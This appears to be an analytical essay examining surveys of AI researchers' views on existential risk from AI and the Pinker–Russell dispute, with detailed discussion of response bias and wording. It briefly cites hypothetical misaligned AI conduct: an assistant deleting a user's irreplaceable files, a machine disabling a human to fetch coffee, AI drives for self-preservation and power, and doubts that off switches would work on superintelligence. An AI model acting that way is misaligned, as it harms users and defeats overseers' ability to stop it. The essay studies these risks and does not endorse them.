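In the same interview, which the magazine edited, Etzioni described his poll inaccurately. He said he had asked the Fellows when there would be a computer "as smart as people are in the broad sense", but he had asked about an intellect much smarter than the best human brains, which is much harder to build. A reader relying on the interview would think a quarter of the Fellows had ruled out human-level AI, when they had ruled out only superintelligence. Etzioni granted that the Fellows could be wrong. He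 also asked whether people should trust "the people with their hands on the pulse or Hollywood". This choice ignored Russell, who was himself an AI researcher.

Etzioni also argued that alarm about AI could do harm. In May 2016 he had published an article in Quartz called "Killer robots won't doom humanity–but our fears of AI might". Etzioni (2017) expanded on this in *Is Artificial Intelligence Good or Evil?*, a lecture at the Stevens Institute of Technology in New Jersey. He thought self-driving technology could prevent many of the more than 30,000 deaths on American highways each year, and that AI could catch the mistakes of exhausted doctors. He quoted Eric Horvitz's remark that the absence of AI was already killing people. He also said the United States would slow its research "at our peril", since China had declared that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030.

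If self-driving cars would save a third of those 30,000 lives, a scare that delayed them by a year would lead to 10,000 deaths. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is centuries away and very unlikely could reasonably refuse to accept that loss.

Slowing AI down would delay such benefits, but in 2016 Dafoe and Russell were asking readers to support research on how to control a machine more intelligent than the people who set its objectives. That research would take up some talented people's time, but it wouldn't keep self-driving cars off the road. Dafoe and Russell compared Etzioni's complaint to telling nuclear engineers who study meltdowns that they are forgetting the benefits of cheap electricity. Etzioni could still reply that the warnings used to raise money for such research also frighten the public, which may then demand a moratorium. Neither side had evidence on how likely that was.

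Dafoe and Russell also wrote that, by Etzioni's logic, people should ignore climate change because its worst effects are more than 25 years off. The comparison shows that distance alone is no excuse for inaction, but it is a weaker argument for starting early on AI. Carbon dioxide builds up with every year of delay, whereas researchers who waited to study superintelligence might learn more about how it would work.

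In his lecture Etzioni illustrated the value alignment problem by imagining that he told his laptop's assistant to reduce his hard drive use, and it deleted a dataset that took years to assemble and every copy of a funding proposal. The assistant would have done him great harm by obeying him. He said that avoiding such harm takes common sense, which had been one of the hardest things to give a machine. He wanted every AI system to have an "impregnable" off switch, and he wanted governments to regulate applications of AI but leave research alone. He and Russell therefore agreed that the problem was real and unsolved, but they disagreed about how much it mattered at that point and whether an off switch would still work on a superintelligent machine.

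Etzioni later explained why he thought people could safely wait. In another article for *MIT Technology Review*, "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization" (February 2020), he listed achievements that would warn people, like canaries in a coal mine, that human-level AI was getting close. According to the summary in *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, they included fully self-driving cars, AI doctors and programs that could set up their own learning problems. If one of these things happened, he expected people to have ample time to design good off switches.

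This argument is stronger than the 2016 one because it doesn't require anyone to know the date, but it depends on how long the work takes. If the canaries gave 10 years' warning and a solution needed 30, people who waited for the canaries would start 20 years late. The forum poster thought that anyone who got as far as self-driving cars and AI doctors would already have solved limited versions of the safety problem, but considered it a separate question whether those solutions would work for AGI.

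Etzioni doesn't seem to have changed his mind much. Early in 2026 he told an audience near Seattle that AI systems were "still tools", though powerful ones, and rejected the idea that they were a new digital species. According to GeekWire, the dangers he discussed there were insecure AI agents and floods of fake media at election time.

### The 113 Fellows who did not answer

The results describe only the 80 Fellows who replied. The other 113 may have thought differently, which would make the percentages wrong for the group as a whole, an error called non-response bias. Assuming that none of the 113 would have chosen a given answer gives the lowest possible percentage for the whole group, and assuming that all of them would have chosen it gives the highest.

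| Answer | Fellows who chose it | Lowest possible share of all 193 | Highest possible share of all 193 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0 | 0% | 59% |
| In the next 10–25 years | 6 | 3% | 62% |
| In more than 25 years | 54 | 28% | 87% |
| Never | 20 | 10% | 69% |

Between 20 and 133 of the 193 Fellows could have believed that superintelligence would never come. Either extreme is very unlikely, because it would require all 113 Fellows who did not reply to agree on whether it would ever come. A milder response bias is quite plausible. If Fellows who thought superintelligence would never come were half as likely to reply as everyone else, about 77 of the 193 held that opinion, or 40 per cent. If they were twice as likely to reply, perhaps because they wanted to contradict Bostrom, the number falls to about 28, or 14 per cent.

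It's hard to guess which way the bias went. When Müller and Bostrom ran their survey, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI since the 1960s, refused to take part. "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire," he told them. He thought talk of imminent superintelligence was misguided, so his refusal left a strong sceptic out of the results. Müller and Bostrom then picked 28 people who hadn't replied and pressed them by email to respond. Only three did. The two from the most-cited group expected high-level machine intelligence sooner than their colleagues had. Three replies are far too few to settle the matter, but they are a reason not to assume that everyone who ignores such a survey thinks like Dreyfus.

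Even so, Etzioni's main finding about dates probably holds. For most of the 193 Fellows to have expected superintelligence within 25 years, at least 91 of the 113 who did not reply (81 per cent) would have had to expect it, compared with 7.5 per cent of those who replied. Walsh's survey, which asked a different group of researchers a better question, also points to late dates.

The poll is also decent evidence that most senior researchers thought superintelligence was possible. Of the Fellows who answered, 25 per cent chose "never". For that to have been the majority opinion among all the Fellows, 68 per cent of those who didn't answer, or 77 people, would have had to share it. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College for the field's fiftieth anniversary, 41 per cent of those who answered a similar question (50 of 123) said that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence.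 The audience and the wording were different, so the lower figure in 2016 doesn't prove that opinion had shifted. But the AI100 panel's statement that same year that superhuman robots were probably not even possible was apparently a minority view among the field's senior members.

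## Surveys that asked how likely a catastrophe was

Etzioni asked the AAAI Fellows when superintelligence would arrive, but not whether it would do harm. Other pollsters did, one as early as 1972. That year Donald Michie, a well-known British AI researcher, polled 67 computer scientists in Britain and the United States who worked in or close to machine intelligence. One question was about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. According to Michie's summary, quoted by Müller and Bostrom, about half called the risk "negligible", most of the others called it "substantial", and a few called it "overwhelming".

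Michie did not report how many of the 67 people polled answered that question. Also, not everyone regards a takeover as a catastrophe, and Moravec, for example, would have welcomed one. Still, the poll is a good reason to doubt that AI researchers ever had a settled opinion that Bostrom could have changed.

### What the figure of 8 per cent meant

Müller and Bostrom put a more precise question to four groups in 2012 and 2013. They asked people to assume that machines would one day be able to do most human jobs as well as an ordinary person. Each person then split a probability of 100 per cent among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The last column gives the mean probability of the worst outcome.

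| Group | Replies | Response rate | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, 2011 | 43 of 88 | 49% | 18% |
| Conferences on AGI, 2012 | 72 of 111 | 65% | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 10% | 6% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 29% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 31% | 18% |

Müller and Bostrom conclude that experts see about a one in three chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. That figure, 31 per cent, comes from pooling all the replies, and Walsh points out that the AGI group, the largest of the four, was also the most eager to take part. For the most-cited authors, the equivalent figure is 21 per cent.

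The AGI group doesn't fit Pinker's idea that people who build AI are calm about it. Nearly all of its members did technical work and wanted the field to return to building general intelligence, yet they gave the highest chance of catastrophe. But Müller and Bostrom had hosted the group's meeting in Oxford together with one on the risks of AGI, so it probably drew people who were already interested in the danger.

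Pinker's endnote cites a survey in nearly the same words that Müller and Bostrom's survey used for its worst option, so he probably meant theirs. It is less certain which of their figures he relied on, or how he read it. The 8 per cent figure for the most-cited authors would have supported his argument best, and it is easy to misread.

The 8 per cent is the average probability that the 29 authors gave to an existential catastrophe if human-level machines arrived. Someone who mistook it for a share of respondents would think that two or three of the 29 feared a catastrophe and the rest did not. The average gives Russell some support, but that misreading would make it seem like strong evidence for Pinker.

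An average of 8 per cent doesn't show how many people were worried. All 29 authors could have answered 8 per cent, or two could have answered 100 per cent, one 32 per cent and the other 26 zero. The actual answers probably fell somewhere between these extremes. Dafoe and Russell reported that more than half of this group gave at least a 15 per cent chance to the two bad outcomes combined, so many more than two or three people had some concern.

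### One set of answers, several headlines

Suppose ten researchers estimate the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, and they answer 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 10, 20 and 50 per cent. The median, halfway between the fifth and sixth answers, is 5 per cent. The mean, the total divided by ten, is 10.3 per cent. Four of the ten, or 40 per cent, put the chance at 10 per cent or more.

A sceptic could accurately report that the typical researcher is 95 per cent sure AI won't cause a catastrophe, or that most researchers put the chance below one in ten. A worried writer could accurately report that researchers put the chance at one in ten on average, or that four in ten of them put it at least that high. But nobody in the group thinks a catastrophe is more likely than not, so it would be false to say that ten per cent of researchers expect one.

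One person accounts for most of the gap between the mean and the median. Without that person's answer of 50 per cent, the mean falls to 5.9 and the median is still 5. If that person had answered 100, the mean would rise to 15.3 and the median wouldn't change. The mean depends heavily on a few very worried people, while the median doesn't reflect how worried they are. Counting the people who reach some threshold avoids both problems, but the result depends on the threshold chosen. If it were 5 per cent instead of 10, the share would be 60 per cent.

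### Russell's argument in the 2016 survey

The best evidence from before Pinker's book comes from a survey by Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* They invited everyone who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. Of the 1,634 people invited, 352 (21 per cent) replied. These were mainstream researchers who had not been selected for an interest in AGI.

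Grace and colleagues' definition of high-level machine intelligence was stricter than Müller and Bostrom's because it required machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their respondents also divided 100 per cent among five outcomes. The median answers were 20 per cent for "extremely good", 25 for good, 20 for neutral, 10 for bad and 5 for "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". So at least half of those who answered put the chance of an outcome about as bad as extinction at 5 per cent or more, assuming such machines would exist.

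These medians add up to only 80 because each person's five numbers totalled 100, but the medians for the five options need not. Scott Alexander, discussing the survey on Slate Star Codex, gave the neutral figure as 40 instead of 20, which brings the total to 100. He also compared the 5 per cent with the 8 per cent from Müller and Bostrom's most-cited authors, and thought the two groups looked much the same. They may have been, but he was comparing a median with a mean, and in the example above those differ by a factor of two within a single group.

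The survey also tested Russell's case directly. Grace and colleagues showed respondents an excerpt from his 2014 comment on Edge.org, in which he warned that a very capable machine will give you "exactly what you ask for, not what you want". They then asked whether this argument pointed at an important problem:

- No, not a real problem: 11 per cent
- No, not an important problem: 19 per cent
- Yes, a moderately important problem: 31 per cent
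- Yes, an important problem: 34 per cent
- Yes, among the most important problems in the field: 5 per cent

In January 2019 Pinker wrote that most AI researchers dismissed the existential threat. His claim is hard to reconcile with these answers, which Grace and colleagues had released 20 months earlier. Only 30 per cent of respondents chose one of the two "no" answers, and 70 per cent thought the problem at least moderately important. The question didn't test Pinker's claim directly, since a researcher could accept Russell's point about faulty objectives but picture a wrecked factory rather than the end of humanity. But for most respondents to have dismissed the existential threat, many who accepted the problem must have rejected its worst consequence, and the median of 5 per cent counts against that.

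The answers to the next question supported Pinker much more strongly. Asked how valuable it was to work on this problem now, compared with other problems in the field, 22 per cent of respondents said much less valuable, 41 per cent less valuable, 28 per cent equally valuable, 7 per cent more valuable and 1.4 per cent much more valuable. People who think other problems in their field are more valuable to work on are not losing sleep over this one, which was all that Pinker's original sentence said of them. But respondents did not dismiss the problem as easy. A third thought it harder than other problems in the field, and about a quarter thought it easier.

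Grace and colleagues also asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, which they defined as research aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI rather than making it more capable. Of those who answered, 35 per cent wanted more and 12 per cent much more, while 41 per cent thought the present level about right and 11 per cent wanted less or much less. The question's four examples included both work on long-term existential risks and work on making algorithms easier for people to understand, so someone who cared only about the latter could also have asked for more safety research. Only 167 people received this question, so the share wanting more could easily have been several points higher or lower by chance.

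Alexander, who disclosed that Katja Grace was his girlfriend, concluded that anyone who said real AI researchers didn't believe in safety research was now "just empirically wrong". He was puzzled that so few researchers thought this work urgent. He reckoned that half of the experts saw at least a 10 per cent chance of above-human AI within ten years, 40 per cent thought an intelligence explosion more likely than not, and 70 per cent accepted Russell's argument. Multiplying these figures, he estimated that 14 per cent believed hostile, superintelligent AI might arrive soon.

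The multiplication works only if the three opinions are unrelated, and Alexander acknowledged that he did not have the individual answers. With those percentages, the share holding all three opinions could be anything from zero to 40 per cent. He suspected that the experts were like people who accept every step of an argument for giving their money away but do not give it away. He also considered a more charitable explanation, that they thought the problem was real but that work on it could wait.

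Four in five of the people invited did not reply, so non-response bias is a bigger worry here than in Etzioni's poll. Grace and colleagues tried to limit it by leaving the survey's subject and aims out of the invitation. They also looked up a sample of non-respondents, who were somewhat more senior (an average of 11.1 years in the field against 8.6) and more widely cited than those who replied. That comparison can't rule out a difference in opinion, but people who ignored the email had little way of knowing that the survey was about catastrophe.

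### The 2019 survey

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) repeated the question about outcomes with researchers who had published at the same two conferences. Most of them answered in September and October 2019, after *Enlightenment Now* came out and before Pinker's conversation with Russell. New respondents had to imagine machines that could do more than 90 per cent of economically relevant tasks better than the typical person paid to do them. People recontacted from the 2016 survey got the older definition.

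The median chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, from 373 answers, was 2 per cent, down from 5 per cent in 2016, but the rest of the answers don't suggest that worry fell so sharply. When Zhang and colleagues combined all five outcomes on a scale where 0 is neutral and 1 is "on balance good", the average was 0.59, against 0.52 in 2016, a difference that chance could explain. Pinker's book came out between the two surveys, so the same question in early 2018 would probably have produced a median from 2 to 5 per cent.

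The response rate depends on who is counted. *Forecasting AI Progress* gives it as 20 per cent of 2,652 authors. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) used the same survey for other questions and gives the rate as 17 per cent of 3,030 people, a total that includes people from the 2016 survey.

In this second paper they report that 68 per cent of respondents wanted AI safety to have a higher priority, compared with 47 per cent in 2016. But they had changed the definition of safety, which in 2019 meant making AI systems "more robust, more trustworthy", and better at doing what the operator intends. Nearly any engineer would want more of that, and Zhang and colleagues themselves warned that the new wording might explain the increase.

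Researchers also rated how important it was, over the next ten years, for companies and governments to manage various problems carefully. Most problems scored about 2.5 out of 3, with bias in criminal justice and the safety of self-driving cars among the highest. Researchers rated value alignment as important too, though less so than the American public had in a 2018 survey. The definition of value alignment was very broad, covering any AI that is safe, trustworthy and in line with human values, so these answers can't show how many researchers had superintelligence in mind.

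### Language researchers and nuclear war

Most of these surveys came from people who study the dangers of AI, which could have shaped the results. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) came from researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI concerned with human language, who wanted to know what their colleagues thought about a range of controversies. They ran the survey in May and June 2022, half a year before ChatGPT appeared.

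On one survey item, 36 per cent of respondents who took a side agreed, at least weakly, that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". The other 64 per cent disagreed.

The wording makes the 36 per cent hard to interpret. "Plausible" might mean one chance in three to one person and one in a thousand to another. An all-out nuclear war would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors recovered. Someone could also agree because they feared that a faulty warning system would set off the missiles, without believing in superintelligence.

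Some respondents complained that the comparison was far too strong and said they would have agreed with a milder one. Michael and colleagues therefore thought 36 per cent understated how many people were seriously concerned about harm from AI. That is reasonable for harm in general, but as a measure of concern about existential risk, the figure could be too high or too low. Other respondents objected to the idea that AI systems make decisions, since people choose the data, the design and the uses.

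The sample was also weaker than Grace and colleagues'. Michael and colleagues counted 327 people who had written at least two papers for the field's main venues in the past three years, about 5 per cent of the 6,323 who qualified. They recruited openly, with emails, posts on Twitter, and stickers at a conference. Americans made up 58 per cent of the respondents but 35 per cent of the members of the field's association.

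Michael and colleagues also asked respondents to guess how many others would agree with each statement, which helps show how far to trust researchers who describe what their colleagues think. One statement was that existing methods, given enough data and computing power, would solve practically any important problem in the field. On average, respondents guessed that 47 per cent would agree, but only 17 per cent did.

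Russell, Ng and McAllester had all described the mood of their field from personal experience. They were well placed to observe it, but so were the respondents who misjudged their colleagues' views by 30 points. Respondents were more accurate about whether their colleagues thought that understanding AGI and its benefits and risks should be a significant priority for NLP researchers. They expected a nearly even split, and 58 per cent thought it should. Pinker considered AGI barely coherent, so he might have expected many respondents to reject the question. They could have called it ill-posed, but on every question in the survey fewer than one in five declined to take a side for any reason.

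### The same questions in 2022 and 2023

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, repeated the 2016 survey twice, keeping its definition of high-level machine intelligence. In the summer of 2022 they wrote to a random half of the authors from the same two conferences, and 738 (17 per cent) replied. In October 2023 they invited authors from five conferences and a journal, and 2,778 (15 per cent) replied.

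| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median chance of an "extremely good" outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Median chance of an "extremely bad" outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Share wanting more priority for safety research | 49% | 68% | 70% |

The 49 per cent for 2016 is Grace and colleagues' later figure; the original paper gave 47 or 48. Grace and colleagues used the 2016 wording again in 2022 and still got 68 per cent, which settles the doubt Zhang and colleagues had raised about the definition of safety research. Support had grown, at least among people who answer such surveys.

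The median for the worst outcome never changed, but between 2022 and 2023 the share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 per cent chance fell from 48 to 38 per cent, and the mean fell from 14 to 9 per cent. Between the two surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Hinton and Bengio signed the statement on extinction. If those events had made the field as a whole more worried, both figures should have risen. The wider choice of venues in 2023 probably doesn't explain the fall, because researchers from the two original conferences answered much like everyone else that year.

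The 2022 survey is therefore the best guide to opinion just before 2023. Nearly half of those who answered put the chance of something like extinction at one in ten or more, before most of the public had used a chatbot like ChatGPT. The answers show neither a consensus that AI is dangerous nor the nearly unanimous calm that Pinker's comparison with climate science suggested.

Support for Russell's argument also grew. In 2016, 39 per cent of respondents put the problem in one of the two highest categories of importance. By 2023, 54 per cent did, including 13 per cent who thought it among the most important problems in the field. The share who considered it harder than other problems rose from 33 to 57 per cent. But respondents still did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems.

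Optimism and worry often went together. In 2023, 68 per cent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48 per cent of these optimists also gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome. Either side of the dispute could have claimed this group, which made up about a third of all respondents.

Most of these people would have sounded optimistic in a poll that didn't mention catastrophe, because someone can expect AI to turn out well and still see a 5 per cent chance of disaster. Grace and colleagues describe another survey, from 2023, in which the Generation Lab, a polling firm, asked 216 computer science professors how they felt about where "we will land with AI in the end". Some 72 per cent were optimistic and 17 per cent pessimistic.

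Sceptics could find other support in the 2023 answers. Fifty-five per cent of respondents said that people's concerns about future AI came to a large extent or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research, which fits Pinker's report that researchers were annoyed by hype. Grace and colleagues also asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information came top, with 86 per cent choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern. Ranked by extreme concern alone, a powerful AI with badly set goals causing a catastrophe came seventh. Of eleven traits that AI systems might have by 2043, respondents thought taking action to gain power the least likely, much as LeCun would have predicted.

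Grace and colleagues did more to address non-response than anyone before them. They paid participants $50 and said in the invitation only that the survey was about the future of AI progress. Authors with more than 1,000 citations were less likely to reply, but among those who did, seniority made little difference to the answers about extremely bad outcomes. Only about 10 per cent of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so the respondents were not mostly campaigners. Still, 85 per cent of the researchers they reached did not answer, and some invitees would have known from earlier publicity what the questions were about.

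### How far the wording changed the answers

In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked everyone the general question about outcomes, then asked each person one of three more direct questions. These questions were about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which is close to the usual meaning of an existential catastrophe.

| What people estimated | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
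|---|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causing it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances causing it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

It makes sense that fewer people gave a high probability to a catastrophe within 100 years, since that is less likely than one at any time. But the median for extinction through losing control of AI was twice as high as the median for extinction from AI advances in general. The first can't be more likely than the second, because losing control is only one of the ways in which AI advances could end in extinction. People might also use an obedient AI to kill everyone. Perhaps naming a cause made the disaster easier to imagine.

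The doubling reflects only a small difference in the answers. Few people give answers between 5 and 10 per cent, so the median tends to jump from one to the other. Here the share giving at least 10 per cent rose only from 47 to 51 per cent, but that took it past one half, so the median jumped too. Different people answered the two questions, so chance alone could explain the four-point gap. Anyone who quotes "5 per cent" or "10 per cent" as the expert view is relying on a very small difference in opinion.

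Wording had a much larger effect on dates. In 2016 the combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years. When Grace and colleagues asked a similar group when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, the answer was 122 years. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Russell's claim that most experts expected human-level AI around the middle of the century depended on the question about tasks. The answers about occupations implied a date around the middle of the next century.

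A smaller change in wording also affected the answers. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked some people for the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 50 per cent chance of existing, and others for its chance of existing by certain years. The first group's answers put the 50 per cent chance 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. But adding research on bias in AI to the survey's examples of safety research did not change support for giving safety research more priority.

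These surveys may have made it hard to report a very small risk. Müller and Bostrom's form accepted only whole percentages, so a researcher who thought the chance of catastrophe was one in 100,000 had to enter either zero or 1 per cent, which was a thousand times too high. In surveys that accepted any number, some people may have written 5 per cent to mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out".

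Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Karger and others (2023) that gives some support to this suspicion. College graduates estimated the existential risk from AI, some of them after seeing the odds of various rare events. Those who had seen the odds gave much lower estimates, and the answers to different ways of asking differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, or a factor of almost a million. Grace and colleagues suggest that AI researchers may be steadier because they are used to numbers, but their survey did not test this. Without such a test, a median of 5 per cent is better evidence that researchers don't rule out a catastrophe than that they think it has a one in twenty chance.

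### After October 2023

Grace and colleagues stopped collecting answers on 24 October 2023. AI systems have changed greatly since then, and Hinton's change of mind earlier that year showed how quickly an expert can revise an estimate in response to such changes. These percentages are therefore a poor guide to what researchers think at the end of 2026. The letter that employees of the leading AI companies signed in July 2026 suggests that concern has grown among people close to the strongest systems, but a list of signatures doesn't show the median estimate of the risk.

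Prominent experts showed no sign of consensus in 2025. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* puts Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99 per cent and LeCun's at effectively zero.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a poll of the audience at a Harvard event, who were not selected as AI researchers. The poll used a slightly altered version of Grace and colleagues' question about AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40 to 60 per cent band and the mean was 50.5 per cent. The researchers surveyed in 2023 had given a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. Two years of AI progress and the change in wording may each explain part of the gap. But the audience had chosen to attend an event about existential risk, and a survey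 of AI researchers that attracted only people equally interested in the subject could have been just as skewed.

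## Whether AI researchers were the right people to ask

Most of the surveys went to people who publish research on building AI. Some critics thought that even a poll with a perfect response rate would have settled nothing, because being good at building AI systems doesn't make someone good at judging how those systems will affect the world decades later.

People who disagreed about the danger could agree that AI researchers were not necessarily the right people to ask. In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks a catastrophe is almost certain, compared AI researchers to experts on cement, who know a great deal about buildings but not necessarily where the emergency exits should go. He added that if every mathematician believed 2 + 2 = 5, they would all be wrong, since "you don't get to vote on reality or truth". This example gives his argument limited support, because a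 layperson who disagreed with every mathematician about a sum would have good reason to doubt his own answer.

Fisher and Severini (2025), two political scientists at Georgetown University, reached a similar conclusion from a more sceptical starting point. In *Making AI Inevitable*, they argue that predictions about AGI rest on beliefs about history and technology that knowledge of neural networks cannot settle, such as the belief that progress will keep accelerating rather than level off. They think those who expect AGI to transform society have the harder case to prove. They also object to Bostrom's use of surveys because many of the researchers he polled had probably absorbed older speculation about a coming singularity. In their view, the polls only gave that speculation "an air of scientific credibility".

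Fisher and Severini also describe the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden as a strong sceptic, someone who thinks very long-range predictions about technology are either meaningless or not worth much attention. This view does not support Pinker, because it applies equally to a prediction that AI will be harmless in 2100.

### The record of AI forecasts

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that intelligent machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in about 1978. By 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years.

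Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down these predictions for the Open Philanthropy Project, which was investigating the risks of advanced AI. He also looked at the dates Michie's 67 computer scientists had predicted in 1972. Some 27 per cent expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent later than that. So more than half of them wrongly expected such machines by 2022.

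Still, AI researchers' forecasting record isn't as bad as its reputation. The most notorious forecast, which a 1970 *Life* article attributed to Marvin Minsky, was that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article contained many other errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald". Muehlhauser's impression was that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, partly because the early failures had made them cautious.

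Sceptics have made bad forecasts too. Theodore Modis, a critic of the singularity, believes that nearly all growth follows an S-shaped curve, which rises steeply and then flattens. In 2005 he fitted such a curve to internet use and expected it to stop at about 72 per cent of the population. Fisher and Severini point out that internet use in the United States has reached about 92 per cent and is still rising. Halfway up, an S-curve looks much like the start of endless growth, so forecasters often can't tell the two apart from the data alone.

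More recently, forecasters have made the opposite error and underestimated AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 people, including experts on particular threats to humanity and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts had put the probability of this at 8.6 per cent and the superforecasters at 2.3 per cent, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025).

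These mistakes concern what AI would be able to do and when, and someone who got both wrong could still be right about the danger. The institute checked whether more accurate forecasters were more or less worried about existential risk, using the 38 questions it had answers to by 2025, on subjects from AI to hydrogen prices. It found no correlation. The test is limited, since someone may be good at predicting the price of hydrogen in 2024 and bad at predicting what will happen by 2100, but the result supports neither Pinker nor Russell.

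### How many had studied the arguments

Yampolskiy complained that many people who comment on AI safety seem unaware that there is a literature on it. Severin Field tested this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* by asking 111 AI experts, mostly academics, how well they knew certain terms. One was "instrumental convergence", the idea that machines with very different goals would seek many of the same means, such as staying switched on. Of the experts, 63 per cent had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and 21 per cent knew it well or fairly well. Only 2 per cent were as unfamiliar with logistic regression, a basic statistical method.

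Asking researchers whether they know the term "instrumental convergence" tests their vocabulary, and a person can understand the idea without knowing its name. Anyone can follow Russell's example of it, a machine that disables a human in order to fetch coffee. In Field's survey, 51 per cent agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, so many respondents roughly accepted the conclusion even though they hardly knew the term.

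Field's survey also took place well after the 2023 statement on extinction had put the subject in the news. Researchers were probably less familiar with the subject in 2018. If so, many of those whom Pinker counted as dismissing the threat had never examined the case for it. But unfamiliarity can't explain the views of the best-known sceptics. LeCun had argued the details with Russell in public and still thought the danger negligible.

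### Money and reputation

Yampolskiy also thought that AI researchers had a conflict of interest, because their careers and funding depend on nobody stopping their work. He compared them to tobacco companies that assured the public for years that cigarettes were safe. In 2016 he and a co-author published a paper on how someone might deliberately build a malevolent AI, and senior researchers contacted them, worried that it might hurt the field's funding.

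Seth Baum, who runs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, wrote two papers in 2018 about scepticism towards superintelligence. According to his *October Newsletter*, one describes how people might use this scepticism for political ends, and the other looks for remedies. Baum thought some academics might be playing down superintelligence to protect their field's reputation. AI researchers had reason to be nervous about hype, since early promises had not been fulfilled and a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill in 1973 had led Britain's research council to slash its support for AI. Baum thought this motive had weakened by 2018, when AI was booming and its researchers had no trouble finding jobs.

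Baum himself recorded evidence against the theory that self-interest leads to dismissal. Of the 45 projects then trying to build AGI, a survey had found only two that dismissed concerns about its risks. If money and ambition reliably led people to dismiss the danger, many more of these projects should have done so.

Others argued that people who warned of the danger might also have something to gain. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Fisher and Severini quote, accused some company heads of talking up the danger so that regulation would shut out their competitors. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that AI Impacts, which ran Grace and colleagues' surveys, had taken money from backers of effective altruism, a movement that had supported campaigns about AI's existential risks. Some researchers suspected that the funding had influenced how AI Impacts framed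 its survey questions. Yampolskiy admitted in his acknowledgements that, as an AI safety researcher, he would benefit if his field flourished.

Almost everyone who knows the subject well has a stake in it, so excluding people with a stake would leave hardly anyone to ask. Having a stake also doesn't show that someone's argument is wrong. It is mainly a reason to put less trust in bare assertions, such as a signature or a percentage on a form, and to ask for the reasoning behind them.

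### The charge of denial

Yampolskiy compared doubts about AI risk to the denial of climate science. He adapted a definition of climate change denial, defining "AI risk denial" as denial, dismissal or unwarranted doubt that "contradicts the scientific consensus on AI risk".

The definition requires a consensus, and Yampolskiy had trouble showing that one existed. He claimed there was broad agreement within the AI safety community "and beyond it", and cited open letters, including a 2015 letter that Etzioni and LeCun had both signed. Yet in his conclusion he wrote that AI safety had started outside academia because of "skeptic attitudes from the majority of mainstream AI researchers". If most of the field was sceptical, its sceptics weren't defying a scientific consensus. Yampolskiy had also insisted that truth isn't decided by vote, which makes it hard for him to use a consensus against his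 opponents.

He himself gave up much of the comparison. He reserved "denial" for people who reject the risks of AI systems that already exist. He thought "skepticism" was a reasonable word for doubts about superintelligence, because the evidence was weaker and nobody could test machines that did not yet exist. By that distinction, Pinker's doubts about human extinction count as skepticism rather than denial.

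Baum distinguished scepticism that aims to understand a question better from scepticism that serves some other purpose, as when tobacco companies promoted doubt about the link between smoking and cancer. In 2018 he found only hints of the second kind in the debate over superintelligence, and nothing like the tobacco industry's campaigns. He also advised people to "redouble efforts to build scientific consensus on superintelligence", which implies that there was no consensus yet. Yampolskiy quotes this passage with approval.

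Russell's use of the word "denialism" is easier to defend because his complaint was narrower. He meant colleagues who answered warnings by denying that AI research would ever achieve its own long-term goals. He compared them to a bus driver who heads for a cliff and promises his passengers that the bus will run out of petrol first. That answer is odd whether or not experts agree on how dangerous AI is.

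### Asking the specialists instead

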